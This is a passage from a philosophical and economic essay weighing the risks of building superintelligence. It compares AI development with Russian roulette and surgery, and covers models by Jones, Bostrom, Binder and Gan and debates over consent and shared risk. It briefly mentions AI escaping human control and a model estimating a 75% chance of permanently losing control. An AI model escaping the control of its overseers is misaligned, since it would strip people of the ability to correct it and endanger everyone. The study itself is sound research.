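In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this kind of reasoning to a whole society, asking how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. The working paper appeared in a journal in 2024.

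He begins with the value Americans put on their own lives. A typical figure for a 40-year-old with 40 years left is $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

In the simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that society uses it, but each year also carries a 1% risk of extinction. Society should continue as long as

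yearly growth > yearly risk × value of a year of life

with the value of life measured in years of consumption. At present the right-hand side is 1% × 6, or 6%, so it is worth starting. As people become richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and society should stop when it is worth ten. If the risk is 2% a year, the right-hand side is already 12%, and society should not use the AI at all. Jones says that he made up both risk figures for illustration, so the model can't show which of these situations people are in.

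How soon society should stop using the AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists represent with a number called γ (gamma). If the risk of extinction is 1% a year and γ is 1, meaning every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, society should use the AI for 40 years. People would then be 55 times as rich, but society would have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. If γ is 3, society should stop when the total risk reaches about 2%.

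When γ is above 1, well-being has an upper limit, however much a person consumes. If γ is 2, an average American's life is worth 6 units a year by Jones's figures, and the limit is 7. The highest acceptable risk under the break-even formula is then 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. So if people would otherwise keep their present standard of living, even infinite wealth would not justify a one-in-six chance of death. If γ is 1, about $133,000 a year would be enough.

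Jones then considers a model in which the whole risk comes at once. His formula for the highest acceptable risk still has the form 1 − B/G, but B is now the total welfare of everyone, present and future, without AI, and G is the total with AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately. He also considers a case where AI halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The highest acceptable risks are as follows.

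| | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ just above 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or 3, wealth alone falls far short of justifying a one-in-six risk, but the risk is acceptable if AI also halves the death rate. Extra money to spend in a year eventually stops making much difference to a person, whereas an extra year gives her more time to enjoy what she has. The promise of longer lives is therefore a stronger argument for a large gamble than the promise of riches.

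The results for γ near 1 are hard to believe. If γ is exactly 1, society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, a conclusion Jones himself finds unappealing.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the limit on acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, it lowers the limit from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't reduce the death rate, because a longer future is at stake. If AI halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30% to 91%. In the 91% calculation, Jones in effect discounts future welfare at 0.05% a year in the world with longer lives and at 0.55% in the other, so the world with longer lives is worth about eleven times as much. Part of the difference comes from population growth, since births stay the same while fewer people die. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling everyone's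 lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

Even 50% is startling, and it depends on adding up welfare across generations. On a person-affecting view, the longer lives of people who will exist only if humanity survives are not a reason to put everyone alive today at risk.

The averages also hide disagreement between rich and poor. Jones points out that poorer people would accept more risk, because extra consumption is worth more to them. If γ is 1, a woman who consumes a tenth as much as the average American values a year of life at about 3.7 years of her consumption. She would want to use the AI even at a risk of 2% a year, at which the average American would want to stop. This assumes that her income would grow by 10% a year, which is not guaranteed.

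Jones notes two reasons why the true limits might be lower. First, it may be better to wait while researchers make AI safer. Second, his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, but many people feel that extinction is worse.

### Aaronson's Faust parameter

In March 2023, while working on safety at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that he might accept a chance of existential catastrophe as high as 2% in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He called this chance his "Faust parameter".

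Some readers took this for his estimate of the danger from AI. He replied that he had never said so, but when he did estimate it, he also gave a probability of around 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least about as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured going ahead with extreme caution. The two figures happen to match, but if he learned that the danger was really 10%, he could revise his estimate without changing the risk he was willing to take.

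By the break-even formula, a 2% limit implies that the answers would make humanity's future about 2% more valuable. For a person with 40 years left, that equals about ten extra months. A 2% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths, though ten months may seem little to give up for the deepest truths about the universe. A person who cares little about mathematics or physics might not give up ten months for the answers, let alone risk her children's lives for them.

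Häggström instead describes the reward as the hope that AI will protect humanity from other dangers, which would benefit even people with no interest in the great questions. He declines to name a limit on acceptable risk, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He also warns that developers might apply the same limit separately to each new model, which would let the total risk keep growing.

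In the legend, Faust bargains with his own soul, whereas Aaronson's gamble would also put everyone else's life at stake.

### Whose attitude to risk should count?

Buchak argues that people should be more cautious when choosing for others than they need to be when choosing for themselves. Someone who doesn't know how a stranger feels about risk should choose as if the stranger were as risk-averse as a reasonable person can be. Buchak contrasts this with matters of taste. If most people prefer chocolate ice cream, that is a reason to order chocolate for a stranger, even if a sizeable minority prefers vanilla. But when a sizeable minority would refuse a dangerous gamble, the fact that most people would take it isn't a strong enough reason to take it for a stranger.

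On this view, the housemate can't defend firing at the sleeping woman by saying that he would gladly take the same risk himself for 48 more years of life. He would have to offer a reward that would satisfy the most cautious reasonable person. If some reasonable people would refuse a one-in-six chance of death even for an endless life, no reward would be enough, unless he knew that she was more willing to take risks than they are.

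The philosopher Richard Pettigrew agrees that cautious people should count for more, but he thinks Buchak's rule is too strict. He imagines eight climbers on one rope, whose leader must decide whether to attempt a dangerous stretch without time to ask the others. If she falls, they will all be badly hurt. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, even though she knows that five of the eight would go on. But he doesn't think the most cautious person should always prevail. For example, a government may build nuclear power stations if the great majority think the benefits are worth the danger, even though a reasonable person may disagree. He leaves open how much extra weight the cautious should have.

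Pettigrew then shows that risk aversion can count against preventing extinction, although people who want to prevent it usually assume the opposite. If humanity survives, its future might be extremely good or extremely bad. In his example, there is a one-in-100,000 chance of a billion years of great happiness, and a one-in-ten-million chance of a billion years of misery that is as bad as the happiness is good. There is a 1% chance of extinction within a century, and nearly all the remaining probability goes to middling futures. Preventing extinction makes the happy future and the miserable one more likely in the same proportion. Since the happy future is a hundred times as likely, expected value strongly favours preventing extinction.

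A moderately risk-averse person gives more weight to the worst outcome and less to the best. Suppose she follows Buchak's theory and raises the probability of getting at least a given outcome to the power of 1.5. She then weights the happy future as if its chance were about one in 32 million and the miserable one as if it were about one in seven million. The misery now outweighs the happiness, so under the theory, anyone about this cautious or more so should hasten extinction. Pettigrew adds that if people should be extra cautious when choosing for others, the same conclusion may hold even for someone who isn't risk-averse herself.

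He doesn't claim to have proved that anyone should do this, and the argument depends on several assumptions that people can reject. It counts only pleasure and pain, so the result could change if art, knowledge or the mere existence of humanity is valuable in itself. It also depends on how likely the miserable future is. And many people would see good reason to doubt a theory that recommends ending humanity to avoid a one-in-ten-million chance of misery.

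The argument doesn't help the man with the revolver. Death is the worst thing the shot could do to the sleeping woman, so being cautious on her behalf means not firing. What caution requires on humanity's behalf is equally clear only if extinction is the worst outcome anyone has reason to fear.

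## Is a risky technology more like surgery than Russian roulette?

A man with advanced coronary artery disease expects to live for several more months. A bypass operation could kill him, but if it goes well he will gain many years of better health. If he agrees, nobody would say he is playing Russian roulette, even if his odds of survival are no better than the game's.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that humanity is in much the same position as this patient. He thinks Hunt, Yampolskiy and Russell, among others, have chosen the wrong analogy for advanced AI. A person handed a revolver can put it down and stay safe, but in Bostrom's view humanity has no safe option, because about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and new weapons may kill many more. In reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate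 Soares's book against building superintelligence, he says one could equally claim that everyone dies if nobody builds it. Superintelligence might kill everyone, but it might also cure diseases, restore the old to youthful health and help to prevent wars.

The contrast with roulette is limited, because the sleeping woman will also die one day, even if her housemate puts the gun away. The heart patient differs from her because the dangerous operation might cure him. The surgery comparison therefore depends on how much good superintelligence would do, as well as on how bad things are without it.

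### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence immediately and never launching one. Without it, he gives the average person 40 more years, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, he supposes that medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy when the risk *x* satisfies

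(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means any risk below about 97%. This is the break-even formula with B at 40 and G at 1,400. A one-in-six risk passes easily, since it leaves the average person with an expected 1,167 years.

The result also holds for shorter lives. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, still twice the risk in Russian roulette. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, the highest acceptable risk would be 67%.

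The calculation needs three assumptions. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, counting only people alive now. He measures their interests in years of life, which he later adjusts for quality. He also assumes that a successful launch brings longer lives. He calls 1,400 years conservative because a superintelligence might prevent accidents and infections as well as ageing. But a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could still find ageing hard to reverse, so the estimate is conservative only if ageing can be reversed.

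The model also treats every failure as death. If a small group used an obedient superintelligence to enslave everyone else, the outcome might be worse for most people than dying. Bostrom points to an error in the other direction, since a superintelligence that escaped human control would not necessarily kill everybody.

### Choosing when to operate

A heart patient can also put off the operation until surgeons have a safer method, though he may die while he waits. Bostrom adds this option in a second model. Let m₀ be the yearly rate at which people die before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The risk of a failed launch is p₀ today, and it falls at a continuous rate *k* as researchers make AI safer. If the launch happens after *t* years, a person's expected remaining life is

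E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−kt))/m₁

The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that she survives until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

To find the best moment, compare what she gains and loses by waiting slightly longer. Call the risk at that moment *p*. Waiting gives her a little more ordinary life and lowers the risk at a rate of *kp*, but she may die first and lose her chance of the long life. The gain and loss balance when

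m₁ + kp = m₀(1 − p)

and solving for *p* gives the cut-off

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

If the risk is above p*, waiting is better, and if it is at or below p*, she should want the launch at once.

Suppose safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, which makes *k* about 0.105. The cut-off is then 18.6%. The revolver's one-in-six risk is just below that, so launching immediately is the better choice in the model. At those odds, waiting adds to her life expectancy at a rate of about 25.6 years per year of delay and subtracts from it at a rate of about 29.2. If the risk starts at 20%, she should wait eight months, and at 50%, a little over nine years.

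Being able to wait lowers the highest risk at which launching now makes sense from 97% to 19%. The 97% limit applies only if people must choose between now and never, or if safety work achieves nothing. Even if success made people immortal, the limit with waiting would be only 19.2%. But if success brought 60 years of life, it would fall to 6.4%, and people facing a one-in-six risk should wait about nine years.

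An early launch can be best if safety research progresses slowly, because waiting reduces the risk very little, or if it progresses quickly, because a short wait is enough. For a one-in-six risk, waiting becomes worthwhile once progress exceeds about 11% a year, and on Bostrom's figures for lifespan the best wait is never longer than about 2.7 years.

The verdict in favour of launching immediately is also close. If progress cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth each year, a one-year delay would lower it from 16.7% to 15% and reduce the average person's life expectancy of 1,167 years by about five years, or 0.4%. A five-year delay would bring the risk below 10% and reduce life expectancy by about 4%. Someone who gave even a little weight to anything besides the lifespans of people now alive might prefer to delay.

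### Which deaths count as the disease?

The rate m₀ of 2.5% a year overstates how many people die in the near future. It implies about 200 million deaths a year, whereas Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million, or just under 0.8% of the people alive. The model gets the average remaining lifespan right, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, when most people actually die old. With the actual death rate in the formula, the cut-off falls from 19% to about 6%. The best wait from one-in-six odds is then about nine years, or somewhat less after allowing for the ageing of the present population. The case for launching immediately at those odds therefore depends on the simplifying assumption that deaths are spread evenly.

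The choice of patient makes a larger difference, because it determines what the operation is meant to prevent. Bostrom's patient is an individual, who will die of something. If the patient is humanity, only dangers that could end the species count as the disease, because a species survives the ordinary deaths of its members.

The following calculation is not Bostrom's. Suppose those other dangers add up to a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, that a successful launch would remove them, and that safety work again reduces the launch risk by 10% a year. Replacing m₀ with 0.001 and m₁ with zero gives a cut-off of about 0.9%. The launch risk would take about 27 years to fall that far from one in six. The total chance of extinction, from the launch and the other dangers before it, would then be about 3.6%, compared with 16.7% for launching now. But at the present rate, some 1.7 billion people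 would die during those 27 years. This calculation leaves out such deaths, which are the main reason to hurry in the first one.

On this basis, an immediate launch at one-in-six odds would be justified only if the background risk of extinction were about 2.1% a year or higher. Ord's estimate of one in six over the next hundred years, which includes the risk from AI, is equivalent to about 0.18% a year.

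Damon Binder published a model of this kind in 2021. As Bostrom describes it, Binder weighs the background risk that builds up during a delay against the one-off risk of the launch. The best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, *r*. That means kp/(1 − p) = r, or p = r/(r + k), which is the formula just used. Binder's model and Bostrom's share nearly all their mathematics. Their conclusions about when to launch differ so much because a person is far more likely to die in a given year than humanity is.

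Nobody is safe either way, but launching early and waiting carry different kinds of danger, which weakens the argument from the baseline. An early launch could end humanity, while waiting mostly leads to deaths that happen one at a time and leave other people alive. The surgery comparison hides this difference because a patient faces only one death, with or without the operation.

### Discounting, caution and tests

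Bostrom first extends the model by assuming that people care less about years that are further away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 1.8 times as much as one of 40 years, and the highest acceptable risk when choosing between launching now and never launching drops from 97% to 44%. He then supposes that life after the launch is twice as good, which makes people less willing to wait. Finally, he makes them averse to risk, so that each extra year adds less value than the one before.

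The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting time for each set of assumptions. The times below assume safety progress of 10% a year.

| Assumptions | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also with life twice as good | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
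| Also with risk aversion | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The risk aversion in the last row is mild. Bostrom took it from studies in health economics, and it makes twice as many remaining years about 1.67 times as valuable. Without discounting, a person with this attitude would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double her remaining years. Many people are surely more cautious. Bostrom remarks that few would take a coin flip between dying and doubling their remaining years.

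He also expects safety progress to surge once a superintelligence exists, then slow down. Before then, researchers can only study weaker systems. Afterward, they can examine the real one under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. This often makes it best to develop the system quickly and then pause before deploying it widely, typically for months or a few years. He calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

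In the last model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is when it first exists. Its initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with risk *r* fails with probability *r*. A machine as dangerous as the revolver would therefore pass five times in six. Even so, a pass on the first test lowers the average risk from 40% to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to hold back if it keeps failing, so the launch date can't be fixed in advance.

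Being able to test first is a real difference from Russian roulette, in which the player doesn't look into the cylinder before firing. But a test helps only if the people in charge would act on a bad result, and Bostrom makes its value depend on their willingness to do so. A scan before surgery doesn't help if the surgeon will operate whatever it shows.

### A patient who has not agreed

The heart patient decides for himself whether to have the operation. Häggström complains that Bostrom says "not a word about consent" and thinks the omission suggests a shockingly elitist mindset.

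Suppose that instead of using his revolver, the housemate injects the sleeping woman with a drug that has a one-in-six chance of killing her and otherwise lets her live for 1,400 years. By Bostrom's first model, this is an excellent thing to do for her, since it raises her life expectancy from 40 years to 1,167. The injection could benefit her, as surgery could, but the housemate makes the decision for her, as in the Russian roulette case. He could have woken her and asked, and most people would think he had wronged her terribly, even if she survived.

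When critics raised a similar objection, Bostrom replied that the patient presumably has the final say, and that analysing the trade-offs can still help whoever decides. That is a fair defence of the calculation. But the charge that AI companies are playing roulette with other people's lives is largely about who should decide, which the calculation leaves open. So the calculation can't refute that charge, only the claim that the gamble offers those people nothing.

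A defender of the surgery comparison might say that delaying a technology also affects people who haven't agreed to the delay. A woman dying of cancer may want a superintelligence launched today, and if others delay it, she may die of a disease it could have cured. If everyone had a veto, one healthy person could block the launch.

The woman with cancer has a serious complaint against the people who delay, but a healthy child who dies in a failed launch has a different one. Delay leaves her in a danger she already faced, while the launch exposes the child to a new one. Someone who forces a surgeon out of the operating theatre does harm the patient, but that operation would have endangered nobody else. It is hard to believe that a dying woman has the right to fire a revolver loaded with one bullet at her neighbours, even if that were her only way to get a cure.

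Bostrom's timing formula gives these two people very different limits on acceptable risk, although they must share one launch date. With 10% safety progress a year, someone with ten years left should accept an immediate launch at any risk up to about 48%, while a child with 70 years left should accept it only up to about 11%. If the risk starts at one in six, the child should prefer to wait more than three and a half years.

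Bostrom recognises this conflict. He thinks that giving priority to the worse off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor tend to have less to lose and less time to wait. He also considers an opposing view, that dying before about seventy is bad but living past that age adds little, which would make the best wait considerably longer. He rejects this view, arguing that people undervalue long lives because old age now brings pain, illness and loneliness. He may be right, but this doesn't explain why a ten-year-old should bear a one-in-six risk for the sake of an eighty-year-old.

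The surgery comparison avoids the conflict by treating humanity as a single patient. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. The arithmetic is then the same for a launch with a one-in-six chance of killing everyone and a treatment that is certain to kill a sixth of humanity. The treatment would kill about 1.3 billion people, chosen by lot, and give the rest 1,400 years of life. A surgeon may remove part of a patient's body to save the rest of it, but may not kill one patient to cure five others.

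### Reasons to refuse a longer life

Häggström also doubts that people want what Bostrom's models assume they want. Asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, most people, he expects, would not answer 95%, or 20%, or even 1%, but would find the question mad. He cites no survey, and people often answer strange questions badly. But if a defender of the models replies that people are confused about their own interests, Häggström calls this paternalism, and not a kind that he favours when the price is a 95% chance that everyone dies. (In Bostrom's simplest model, launching at a 95% risk is best if safety research makes no progress.)

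Bostrom considers that people care about one another. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and a young man might want an earlier one for his parents' sake. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. That may be true of concerns about how long other people live, but a father who would accept a risky operation for himself might still refuse one that could kill his daughter too.

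People may also want to go on living in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that AI might explain the world to them better than anyone can now. They may want humanity to continue, too, but he said that this belonged in a study of how to minimise existential risk, which he had set aside.

The objection is to measuring the benefit in years of life, not to comparing AI to surgery, since patients have such values too. A man may refuse an operation that would probably lengthen his life because he wants to attend his daughter's wedding next week, and a good surgeon will not overrule him. The objection also makes consent more important, because others can't judge whether a gamble is good for someone without knowing what she values.

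### The people who would have come later

Bostrom's early papers helped found longtermism, the view that the far future matters greatly to what people should do now. Häggström therefore finds it very uncharacteristic of him to consider only people alive today in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In a note at the head of the online version, Bostrom says he had planned to study the question from an impersonal view as well, but might never do so. He later told critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might form part of a more plausible one.

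One way to test the person-affecting calculation is to apply it to people in the past. Suppose an alchemist in 1800 had offered everyone alive a potion with a 10% chance of giving them all 1,400 years of life and a 90% chance of killing them all. By the first model, they should have taken it. If they had, humanity would probably have died out, and nobody alive today would have been born. Many people will think that a view on which taking the potion was right can't be the whole of morality, but it would be just as odd to say that the people of 1800 should have ignored their own deaths.

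This objection doesn't make roulette the better comparison. The shot at the sleeping woman and the heart operation each endanger one person, and neither could prevent all later generations from existing. Counting future people makes a failed launch worse than either comparison suggests, but it also makes a successful one more valuable if a superintelligence would protect humanity from other dangers. The calculation with a 0.1% background risk crudely accounts for both effects, and it favours a long wait followed by a launch.

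### Waiting for a better surgeon

Bostrom's timing model already allows the patient to wait, so this objection is about how quickly the surgeon will improve. The model takes *k*, the rate of safety progress, as given, but that rate depends partly on how much research the developers do.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) builds on Binder and Bostrom's waiting conditions but treats the productivity of safety research as unknown. In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research to make AI more capable, and research to make it safer. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so Gan's figures come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Based on those judgements, a laboratory that devoted all its computing power to safety would halve the danger from a given AI model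 every 2.9 months.

If the launch risk in Bostrom's model fell from one in six to below 1% in about a year, people should wait that long before launching. If it fell by only 10% a year, they should launch at once. Developers can therefore change the answer by changing how much they prioritise safety. If they have neglected it, they can't defend launching now by pointing to slow progress, just as a surgeon who never practises can't defend operating today by saying that he won't be any better next year.

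Waiting can sacrifice little of a technology's value, even under a strict limit on delay. In Gan's scenario, developing AI at full speed creates a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it. A laboratory could instead do only safety research at first, then follow its original development schedule at most a year late. Computing power grows so quickly that the delayed schedule would use a much smaller share of it, leaving the rest for more safety research. The risk would fall to 8%, and customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The plan works only if safety research is productive enough to meet its limits on danger and delay, and nobody knows in advance whether it will be. A pause also doesn't remove the danger from AI models already in use.

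The patient might also find another treatment. Bostrom accepts that medical progress without superintelligence could change his results considerably. He says it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, because most people alive now could still expect to see the launch. The case for hurrying therefore depends on how likely mortality is to fall. Bostrom models what would happen if it did, but does not estimate the likelihood.

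This objection fits the surgery comparison better than the others do, but it can also revive the roulette comparison. If a year's work would remove most of the risk without sacrificing much, most of the danger in launching today is needless. The court in *Malone* defined malice partly by the needlessness of the act, and a surgeon who kills a patient with a method he could easily have made safe can't excuse himself by saying the patient was ill.

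### From the model to a policy

Bostrom says his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. Nobody can choose the launch date as his models suppose, and trying to delay it might do more harm than good. A ban could drive the work underground or into less scrupulous hands. A ban that exempted the military might encourage more destructive uses and weaken democratic oversight. Computers would keep improving during a pause, so progress might be explosive when it ended. A temporary halt could also become permanent, and then nobody would receive the benefits.

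The caveat does not reassure Häggström. He accuses Bostrom of setting himself up for a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which someone promotes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that humanity should hurry towards superintelligence, and the modest one is that hurrying follows from certain assumptions. Bostrom conceded to other critics that people might well quote the paper this way. The abstract makes this easy, because in it Bostrom states without qualification that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery and not Russian roulette, while the models that follow depend on counting only people now alive.

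His list of dangers includes one that the surgery comparison leaves out. If a country pauses, a more reckless one may go ahead, whereas a patient who postpones an operation can usually expect the same hospital to be there next year. For this reason, Bostrom thinks the leading developer could pause most safely by using up its lead over its competitors, since such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a rival catches up. He adds that it is unclear who is ahead now, and that the lead is only a few months, which is shorter than many of the waits in his tables.

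## Is a gamble with everyone's life just a larger version of a gamble with one?

Suppose each of the world's eight billion people faces one shot from a separate revolver with one bullet in six chambers. About 1.33 billion of them will die. Luck evens out over so many shots, so the death toll would very probably fall within 100,000 of exactly one-sixth of the population. Now suppose that someone fires a single shot on behalf of the whole world. There is a five-in-six chance that nobody dies and a one-in-six chance that all eight billion people do.

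Each person's risk is one in six in both cases, and the expected number of deaths is the same. Under the Risk Thesis, each person also has the same complaint. The separate shots repeat the case of the sleeping woman eight billion times, while the single shot is a *shared risk*, which kills either everyone or no one. If the single shot is morally worse or better than the separate shots, the reason must be how the deaths are grouped or what ends when nobody is left.

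### Equal risks and large disasters

In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that a preference for sharing risks equally conflicts with a preference for avoiding large disasters. For example, Ann could face a revolver with two bullets while Bob faces no danger, or each of them could face a separate revolver with one bullet. The expected number of deaths is one third either way, but the second option shares the risk equally and could kill them both.

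| | Nobody dies | One person dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann faces two bullets | 24/36 | 12/36 | 0 |
| Each faces one bullet | 25/36 | 10/36 | 1/36 |

Someone might prefer the second arrangement because sharing the risk seems fairer. Compared with the first, it adds a one-in-36 chance that nobody dies instead of one person, and a one-in-36 chance that two people die instead of one. If she judges only by the number of deaths, she must think that preventing the first death matters more than preventing the second. A person who wants above all to avoid large disasters thinks the opposite, that each further death is worse than the one before, so nobody who judges only by the number of deaths can hold both views.

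Keeney assumed that individual risks were independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) drops this assumption because storms, terrorist attacks and industrial accidents tend to kill people together. Without it, the conflict can disappear. If Ann and Bob faced one revolver with a bullet marked for each of them, they would have equal one-in-six risks and could never both die. The chances of no deaths, one death and two deaths would be the same as when Ann faced two bullets alone. The paper also proves that when two people's individual risks stay fixed, a stronger correlation between those risks always makes the pattern of deaths more catastrophic. The shared shot is the extreme case, with perfect correlation among eight billion people.

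Everyone's risk is the same whether the shots are separate or shared, so a preference for equal risks gives no reason to choose between them. Yet Keeney's reasoning seems to give someone with that preference a reason to choose the shared shot. If her preference commits her to thinking that each further death matters less than the one before, she should think a one-in-six chance of eight billion deaths is less bad than 1.33 billion certain deaths. She can avoid this conclusion by saying that she cares about who bears the risk as well as how many people die. Her view about Ann and Bob then doesn't commit her to any view about how bad further deaths are.

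Survey evidence mostly goes against the idea that people would accept more small disasters to avoid large ones. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) describes a survey of 222 people about accidents on the London Underground. Only 20% thought 25 to 30 deaths in one accident would be worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents would be worse. In another experiment, 100 of 118 people would have sacrificed one unidentified person in a group of 100 to save the other 99, rather than expose each of them to an independent one-in-100 risk. But when other researchers repeated the experiment, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks.

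The answers also depend on the wording. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that threatened 600 people. One programme would let exactly 400 die. The other offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that everyone would, which makes it a small version of the shared shot. When the experimenters described the results as deaths, 78% chose the gamble, compared with 28% when they described the same results as lives saved.

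Most of these studies concern fewer than a thousand deaths, so they are weak evidence about extinction. If people are numb to large numbers, as some psychologists believe, their answers also reflect a failure of imagination. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives a reason to treat very large disasters differently. He compares a certain loss of 200 lives with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million, about two thirds of the American population. The expected number of deaths is the same, but he argues that losing 200 million people would do more than a million times as much damage to society as losing 200. A country may not survive the loss of most of its doctors, farmers and engineers.

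### Sharing one fate

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling described a case in which people have good reason to share a risk. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available aeroplanes is defective, but nobody knows which. If they take separate planes, one of them will certainly die and the other three will mourn. If they fly together, they have a three-in-four chance of all arriving. Each person's risk is one in four either way, so Schelling thought it should be possible to persuade them to take the same plane.

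The President and Vice President of the United States, by contrast, travel separately. Suppose each flight had a one-in-six chance of crashing. Flying separately would raise the chance of losing at least one of them from 17% to 31%, but lower the chance of losing both from 17% to about 3%. The family wants to avoid bereavement, while the government needs someone left to do the job. Humanity has both concerns. Separate shots would leave most survivors in mourning: a survivor with ten close relatives and friends would have about an 84% chance of having lost at least one. A shared shot would leave nobody in mourning, but it might leave nobody to carry on what people had started.

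Who dies together can matter even when the number of deaths does not change. Suppose a disaster will kill two of the four people in two married couples. In one version it kills either the first couple or the second, and in the other it kills either both husbands or both wives. Everyone has an even chance of dying in each version, but only the second leaves widows or widowers. Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2008), in *Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity*, criticise an earlier theory because it gives no weight to how many people a person dies with.

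Fairness could also distinguish the two gambles. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that fair chances have value even if they don't change the final result. Suppose someone can either give a prize to Ann or toss a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob gets it. Either way, one of them gets the prize and the other gets nothing, so a person who cares only about results should be indifferent. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a chance.

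His point explains why killing everyone born in January or February, about a sixth of humanity, would be an additional injustice compared with firing the separate shots. It doesn't distinguish the separate shots from the shared one, because everyone has the same chance of dying in both.

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, replies to Diamond that if having had a chance matters to Bob, a full description of Bob's situation should already include it. Fleurbaey is more concerned with inequality after the gamble. The separate shots are fair beforehand, but they leave 6.67 billion people alive and 1.33 billion dead, whereas the shared shot leaves everyone with the same fate.

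To take account of this, he finds, for each possible outcome, the level of well-being that would be just as good as the outcome's actual distribution if everyone had it. For anyone who dislikes inequality, that level is below the average. He then takes the expected value of these levels. *Evaluating risky prospects* (Bovens 2014) represents a mild dislike of inequality with one simple way to calculate the level, which is to average the square roots of everyone's well-being and square the result.

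Let survival count as 1 and death as 0. After the separate shots, five sixths of people are at 1 and the rest are at 0, so the average of the square roots is 5/6 and the gamble scores (5/6)², or about 0.69. The shared shot has a five-in-six chance of leaving everyone at 1 and otherwise leaves everyone at 0, so it scores 5/6, or about 0.83. The shared shot scores higher because nobody dies in five of its six possible outcomes, not because equality in death is good. Under this formula, a world with one survivor still scores higher than a world with none.

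Fleurbaey thinks that when everyone is certain to share the same fate, a population is like one person taking a risk, so society should favour a gamble that would raise each person's expected well-being. On his account, one shot that decides everyone's fate is closer to the original case of one person and one revolver than eight billion separate shots are.

He recognises that many people feel a catastrophe must be avoided no matter what, but he suspects they feel this only because a catastrophe might prevent later generations from existing. He sets that worry aside by assuming a fixed population that already includes any future people who matter. This assumption works for a disaster that changes how well future people live, but not for extinction, which determines whether they exist.

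### When nobody is left

In the separate-shots case, the survivors could bury the dead, look after the orphans and keep the hospitals running. They could also punish whoever was responsible and pay the kind of compensation Nozick discussed. Nobody could do any of this after an extinction, but most of these activities matter because survivors have needs. An extinction would leave no orphans, so the lack of anyone to look after them would harm nobody. The absence of survivors adds to the loss mainly if they would have had good lives or continued something worth continuing.

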